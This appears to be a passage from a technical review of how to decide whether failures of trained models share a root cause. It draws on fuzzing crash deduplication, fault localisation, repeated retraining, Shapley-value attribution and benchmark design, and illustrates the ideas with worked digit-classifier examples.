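| Android apps, all seven tests | +1.1 points | +0.1 points |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that keeping the original data is better for driving images and worse for apps. They suggest that images benefit from a full range of visual contexts, while an app is represented as a long list of mostly zeros in which a small change can alter the classification, so it helps to concentrate on the new inputs.

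The conclusion about driving depends on a single test, in which half of the images had been altered to mislead the network. Keeping the original data raised accuracy by 28 points in that test, compared with 8 points for the selected inputs alone. Keeping the original data was slightly better in four of the other seven tests and worse in three, by up to 2.5 points.

For apps, using the selected inputs alone often only made retraining less harmful. Accuracy still fell in 15 of the 28 combinations of test and number of inputs, compared with 20 when the researchers kept the original data. It fell with both procedures whenever the test set mixed apps from 2017, the year of the original data, with apps from 2018 or 2019. An engineer should therefore compare both procedures on held-out labelled inputs and keep the old model if neither improves on it.

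## Deciding when two failures share a root cause

When a model misreads two images of a seven, an engineer may want to know whether one repair will correct both. With two failures in an ordinary program, the engineer can usually find out by making the repair. Trained models have no equally simple test, and the alternative tests can give different results for the same two failures.

### What a patch settles

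Fuzzing, which tests software with random inputs, can produce thousands of crashes from a few bugs. *FuzzerAid* (2022) groups these crashes using a common rule. If a patch stops an input from crashing the program, the crash belongs to the bug that the patch fixes. Two crashes stopped by the same patch therefore share a bug, provided that the patch is minimal. A non-minimal patch that corrected both the leap-year rule and the length of April would make two bugs in the calendar program look like one.

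The rule works only after somebody has fixed the bug, so developers can't use it to decide which failures to examine first. *Failure Proximity* (Liu and Han, 2006) describes the problem as finding the "due-to" relationship, a function that assigns each failure to one fault. Finding it by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers try to approximate it.

### Grouping failures in ordinary programs

Podgurski, Leon and colleagues (2003), in *Automated support for classifying software failure reports*, recorded a profile of each failed run and used clustering and visualisation to group failures with the same or similar causes. Liu and Han object that one bug can be triggered in many ways, so its failures may leave very different profiles, and grouping by profile finds runs that behave similarly rather than runs with the same bug. They instead used a debugging tool to compare each failed run with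 all the successful ones and rank the places in the program where the bug might be. They count two failures as close if their rankings roughly agree.

Jones, Bowring and Harrold (2007), in *Debugging in Parallel*, wanted to give each group of failures to a different developer. Their tool, Tarantula, scores every line of a program:

suspiciousness = f / (f + p)

where f is the share of failed tests that run the line and p the share of passed tests that do. Their example is a short program that finds the middle of three numbers. It has two faulty lines, and four of its ten tests fail, two because of each line. One faulty line runs in two of the four failed tests and two of the six passed ones, so it scores 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.33) = 0.60, the same as two harmless lines. If the developer considers only the two failures that this line causes, f rises to 1 and the score to 0.75, the highest in the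 program. Separating the failures therefore makes the bug easier to find.

Jones and colleagues tested two ways of grouping failures on versions of a European Space Agency program, each with eight known bugs. With several developers working at once, the better method halved the estimated time to remove every failure. The methods formed only about two groups per round of debugging on average. This average could be low even if they kept most bugs separate, because later rounds had fewer bugs left and one bug can hide others until somebody fixes it, for example by making every test fail.

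Crashes leave a simpler clue, the call stack, which lists the function that crashed, the function that called it, and so on. Many fuzzing tools turn the top few entries into a short code, called a stack hash, and treat crashes with the same code as one bug. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes this as one of the oldest and most widely used methods, but reports no known direct test of the assumption that similar crashes come from similar bugs.

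Stack hashing can count one bug as two if the faulty function is called by two others, because the crashes can have different stacks. It can also count two bugs as one if both damage the same data and crash the program in the same place. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) compared stack hashes with known bugs in cxxfilt, a program that decodes names in compiled C++ code. The crashes had 362 different hashes, roughly 100 times the number of bugs.

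Other groupings put failures with different causes in the same group. *Failure Clustering without Coverage* (2019) describes a tool tested at a car company on 8,743 failing tests with 1,531 faults. Testers who inspected only the representative tests from the groups could find more than 80 percent of the faults and save more than 60 percent of the analysis time. The missed faults were presumably in groups whose representatives had failed for another reason. *Parallel debugging* reports a controlled experiment in which grouping by profile was better than fixing one bug at a time but worse than the best existing method.

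### Ranking failures instead of grouping them

In *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*, Chen, Groce and colleagues (2013) studied failures in compilers, which translate source code into programs a computer can run. They had 3,799 inputs that exposed 46 bugs in a C compiler, and 2,603 that exposed 28 bugs in a JavaScript engine. Some bugs caused thousands of times more failures than others, so a developer reading the failures in random order would mostly see the same few bugs.

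The method orders the failures so that each new one is as far as possible from the nearest failure already on the list. Suppose five failures lie on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11 and 20. Starting at 0, the method picks 20, then 10, and leaves 1 and 11 until last. After three failures, the developer has seen one from each part of the line without having to decide how many groups there are.

In all of their case studies, this ranking was faster and more effective than clustering. Compared with a random order, it let a developer find the bugs 4.6 times faster for the JavaScript engine, 32 times faster for crashes of the C compiler, and 2.6 times faster when the C compiler produced wrong code without crashing. A tester could rank misread digits in the same way, but couldn't tell from the ranking how many causes there are.

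To check the ranking, Chen and colleagues set out to make a patched compiler for each of the 74 bugs. A digit classifier is harder to patch this way, so testers have to use other criteria.

### Five criteria for a trained model

| Two failures share a cause if | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| their inputs are similar | the inputs |
| the model gives the same wrong output | the inputs and outputs |
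| the model processes them similarly | the weights and activations |
| one repair fixes both | the means to retrain the model, usually including its training data |
| one change to the input removes both | the ability to run the model on altered inputs |

Similar inputs can fail for different reasons. Two crossed sevens may look almost identical, but one may be a failure because the crossbar misled the model and the other because somebody labelled it as a 1. Conversely, a classifier trained only on centred digits may misread a 3 in one corner and an 8 in another because both are off-centre, though they have little else in common.

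The same wrong output is also weak evidence of a shared cause. A 7 with a faint top stroke and a 4 squeezed into a narrow space can both be misread as 1, but training on more faint sevens would do little to correct the 4. The training set may, though, have contained so many ones that the model predicts 1 for any ambiguous digit. The two failures would then share a cause, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

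HUDD, by Fahmy and colleagues, groups failures by similar internal processing, which seems closer to the cause. But its heatmaps explain the score of the class the model chose, not why that class scored higher than the correct one. Two 7s misread as 1s may have the same heatmap, concentrated on the long stroke, even if a bad scanner erased the top of one and the writer made the top of the other too short. A better scanner would prevent only the first failure.

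Liu and Han's solution, comparing where each failure suggests the fault is, doesn't transfer easily to deep learning either. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four tools that look for faults in how developers built or trained a network. The tools inspect the network's design or monitor its training, then list possible causes such as the learning rate or an activation function. They diagnose the model as a whole, so every misread digit would get the same diagnosis.

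A shared repair is the nearest equivalent of a patch, but it is hard to say when a repair is minimal. Training for twice as long may correct both a crossed 7 and a closed 4, even if adding examples of either one would not correct the other. Some failures also disappear together by coincidence. In the retraining test on the 12-layer network, about 28 percent of the failures in other clusters disappeared. If those repairs were independent, one retraining would fix both failures in about 8 percent of pairs from those clusters (0.28²).

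Changing the input is the only one of the five that intervenes without access to the model's internals or training. If erasing the crossbar from two sevens makes the model read both correctly, the crossbar was necessary for both failures. But if the model barely misreads an image, almost any change, such as a two-degree rotation, may correct the error. The tester should therefore also try equally large changes unrelated to the suspected cause. The change also has to be small, since replacing the image with a perfect 7 would remove any failure.

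Even a well-controlled change identifies only what triggers the failure. Different defects in the model could have the same trigger, as with the road conflicts in Bug2Scenario.

Chen and colleagues shortened their compiler inputs with an automatic tool that removed whatever it could while the failure remained. Of the 2,501 inputs that crashed the C compiler, 1,797 became exact copies of others, compared with only 23 of the 1,298 inputs that made it produce wrong code. A classifier's wrong answer resembles wrong code more than a crash, so reduction alone is unlikely to reveal many duplicates there.

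### Three misread digits

Even a perfectly reliable test of whether failures share a repair wouldn't always sort them into separate groups. Suppose a classifier scores every digit, and its lead is the correct digit's score minus the highest other score, so a negative lead means an error. A crossbar lowers the lead by 3, and faint ink lowers it by 2.

| Image | Lead without these problems | Crossbar | Faint ink | Actual lead |
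|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: crossed 7 | 2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| B: crossed, faint 7 | 4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| C: faint 7 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Suppose that retraining on crossed sevens removes the crossbar's effect. A's and B's leads both become 2, but C's stays at −1. Retraining on faint digits instead raises B's and C's leads to 1 and leaves A's at −1. If failures with a shared repair have a common cause, then A and B have a common cause, and so do B and C, but A and C don't.

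Sharing a root cause is therefore not a transitive relation. Failures A and C can each share a cause with failure B without sharing one with each other. Clustering algorithms such as DBSCAN and K-means can't represent this, because they put each failure in at most one group. They can group B with A, B with C, or all three together, and each choice gets at least one pair wrong.

One of Jones and colleagues' methods has this problem. It links two failures if their most suspicious lines overlap enough, then groups all failures connected by a chain of links. Applied to shared repairs, it would put A, B and C together. Without B there would be two groups, so collecting one more failure would reduce the estimated number of faults from two to one.

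A tester could let B belong to two groups, or count the smallest number of repairs that together fix every failure, which is two here. Either would describe the example better than ordinary clusters do.

A fourth image, D, is a badly written 7 that is both crossed and faint, with a lead of 1 − 3 − 2 = −4. Removing the crossbar's effect raises the lead to −1, and removing the faint ink's effect raises it to −2, so correcting the image takes both repairs. If the tester tries one repair at a time, D appears to share no cause with A, B or C, although it has both of their problems.

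Failures in ordinary programs can have overlapping causes too. If one function returns an empty value and another uses it without checking, a programmer could prevent the crash by changing either function. The programmer usually makes one change and records it, which gives researchers a single answer to compare their groups with. Liu and Han's function assigns exactly one fault to each failure, which is a reasonable simplification for such programs but much less reasonable for a trained model, where nobody has chosen one official repair.

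### Broad and narrow causes

A model might misread a crossed 7 because its training data has too little variety in handwriting, too few crossed sevens, or too few crossed sevens that lean left. All three can be true at once. Fixing the first would probably correct the most failures but require the most new data, while fixing the third might take only a few dozen images.

Fuzzing involves the same choice, and some tools keep two stack hashes for each crash. The coarse hash uses only function names from part of the stack and tends to merge different bugs. The finer hash adds line numbers and the rest of the stack, so it separates more crashes. Testers of trained models could likewise report their clusters at two levels of detail, instead of presenting a single count as the number of faults.

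The more useful level of detail depends on what the team can change. If the team orders new training images by writing style, it needs to know about failures on crossed sevens. A team choosing between two networks may only need to know about a broad weakness in reading unusual handwriting. Chen and colleagues acknowledge "some subjectivity in what constitutes" distinct bugs even for compilers, where they could check each bug with a patch.

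If we merge two failure clusters whenever the same retraining repairs both, we still have to choose how broadly to retrain, because broad retraining may fix both clusters where narrow retraining might fix only one.

### Repairs that work only sometimes

Because training involves chance, a repair may fix a failure in one run and not in the next. A tester therefore has to compare probabilities:

effect of repair r on image x = P(correct after r) − P(correct after retraining without r)

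If a model reads an image correctly in 80 percent of training runs with the repair and 30 percent without it, the repair's effect is 0.50. By this criterion, two failures share a cause if the same repair has a large enough effect on both.

Measuring the repair's effect on individual images requires training the model many times. With n trainings that include the repair and n that don't, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(0.5/n) for an image that the model gets right about half the time. When n is 10, the standard error is 0.22, so only an effect of about 0.45 or more can be clearly distinguished from chance. Detecting an effect of 0.20 requires an n of about 50.

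The tester also has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.20, a repair that has an effect of 0.21 on one image and 0.19 on another counts as fixing only the first, although the two effects are practically the same.

Images whose results vary a lot between training runs can appear to respond to many different causes, as in De Vita and colleagues' mutation experiments. If two such images improve after the same repair, that is only weak evidence that they share a root cause.

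### Several good fixes for one fault

If several repairs work equally well, training the network more times can't determine which one identifies the "real" cause. The search for alternative fixes that Kim and colleagues described in 2025 comes from a 2024 study by Humbatova and colleagues. One network in that study, taken from Stack Overflow, has a known fix that changes its activation functions, loss function and learning rate. The search found 13 other fixes whose average accuracy was at least as high. On average, they differed from the known fix in 9.5 of the network's 12 settings.

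Calling the learning rate the root cause of this network's failures would therefore be somewhat arbitrary. The fix a developer recorded also isn't always the best one. For another network from the forum, the search found 73 alternatives, which were on average about 19 percentage points more accurate than the known fix. Humbatova and colleagues suggest that forum answers sometimes solve only part of a problem.

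The 2025 study extended the work to tools that repair networks, but both studies judge a fix by its average performance. Suppose one fix corrects failures A and B, while another, equally accurate, corrects B and C. The first suggests that B shares a root cause with A, and the second that it shares one with C. If both fixes corrected the same images, choosing between them wouldn't change how the failures are grouped. A table of which fix corrects which failure would show how often each situation occurs, and the researchers could produce one by saving every trained model's predictions.

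### Adding and removing suspected causes

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tests suspected causes of language model failures by changing the input. It first groups problems that require similar reasoning, such as elementary algebra. For each group, a language model compares the wrong solutions with reference solutions, finds where they diverge, and proposes failure modes, such as overlooking a constraint. *TRUE* then merges similar proposals and keeps five for each group.

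The method then adds these failure modes to problems that the tested model solved, and removes or simplifies them in problems that the model failed. If a change alters the correct answer, the method works out the new one. Unlike a clustering algorithm, the method can assign several failure modes to one problem.

To divide responsibility among the failure modes, Yang uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a result among those who contributed to it:

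φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here k is the number of failure modes, S is a set of modes that doesn't include mode i, and v(S) is the result when the modes in S are present. The sum runs over every such S, and each term measures how much adding mode i to S changes the result. The weights average these changes over all the orders in which the modes could be added. Yang defines v as correctness, which would give harmful modes negative values, but the published values are positive, so they presumably measure the loss of correctness.

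With only two suspected causes, the value for one is the average of its effect when added alone and its effect when the other is already present. A failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. The classifier fails on image B only when the image has both the crossbar and the faint ink. Adding the crossbar alone changes nothing, while adding it to the faint image causes the failure, so the crossbar's value is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. The classifier fails on image D when either problem is present alone. Adding the crossbar to the clean image causes the failure, while adding it to the faint image changes nothing, so the crossbar's value is again (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

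The faint ink also gets 0.5 in both cases. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish B, which needs only one repair, from D, which needs two. Reporting the result for every combination would distinguish them, and with five failure modes there are only 32 combinations.

Yang applied the method to six groups of problems in mathematics, logic and programming. The highest value was 0.37, for calculating areas in a group of elementary mathematics problems. In a group of programs with loops, the failure mode with the highest value, 0.27, was applying an update without checking its condition. These values are better evidence of a cause than similar wording because they measure the effect of deliberate changes. But "area calculation" describes a kind of task more than a defect, and adding it may simply make a problem harder. Yang doesn't describe a control in which equally difficult but unrelated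 material replaces the failure mode.

The lists of failure modes were fairly stable when Yang repeated the analysis on different samples. The overlap between lists was usually 0.59 or higher, on a scale where two lists of five with four modes in common score 0.67. The rankings of the modes were less stable. With samples of 40 problems, agreement between rankings was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For five modes, a score of 0.4 means that 7 of the 10 pairs are in the same order. A developer could use the lists to decide what to investigate, but which mode comes first is not very reliable.

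The method needs no access to the model's weights, but it needs the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. As a check, Yang gave GPT-4o-mini its own reasoning steps without the original problem. The model again reached the correct answer for about 95 percent of the mathematics problems it had solved, but only 68 percent of the logic problems. Even a perfect score would show only that the steps are enough to reach the answer, not that the model originally used them.

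### What a benchmark would need

A benchmark for grouping failures needs an independent record of which ones belong together. Researchers can build this record by checking whether one repair fixes several failures, or by changing the input in controlled ways, because both methods test the effect of removing a suspected cause. Similarity in inputs, outputs or internal processing isn't independent evidence, because clustering algorithms already use it to form the groups.

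Attaoui and colleagues' altered images are a partial benchmark for input changes. They have 29 known causes, such as blur and darkness, but each image has only one added cause, so overlapping cases such as B are missing. For defects in the model, researchers have DeepCrime's mutants and some real faults with known fixes. Real faults are scarce. Only 9 of the 58 faulty networks in the collection from which Humbatova and colleagues drew theirs could be reliably reproduced. These collections also record what is wrong with a whole model, but not which of its failures each repair corrects.

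No benchmark seems to provide that information for the natural failures of trained models. One could start with the existing faulty networks and their alternative fixes, train each version repeatedly, and record how often it gives the correct output for each input that originally failed. Humbatova and colleagues already trained each candidate ten times, so saving the predictions would take little extra work, although detecting small effects would require more training runs. The record would cover only the repairs that someone had tried.

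The benchmark should then score pairs of failures instead of requiring one correct set of clusters. In the example with three digits, the correct pairs are A with B and B with C. Grouping A with B and leaving C alone finds one of the two pairs and adds no wrong ones. Grouping all three finds both pairs but wrongly adds A with C. Such a score would penalise both splitting and merging, and it would allow a failure to have more than one cause.
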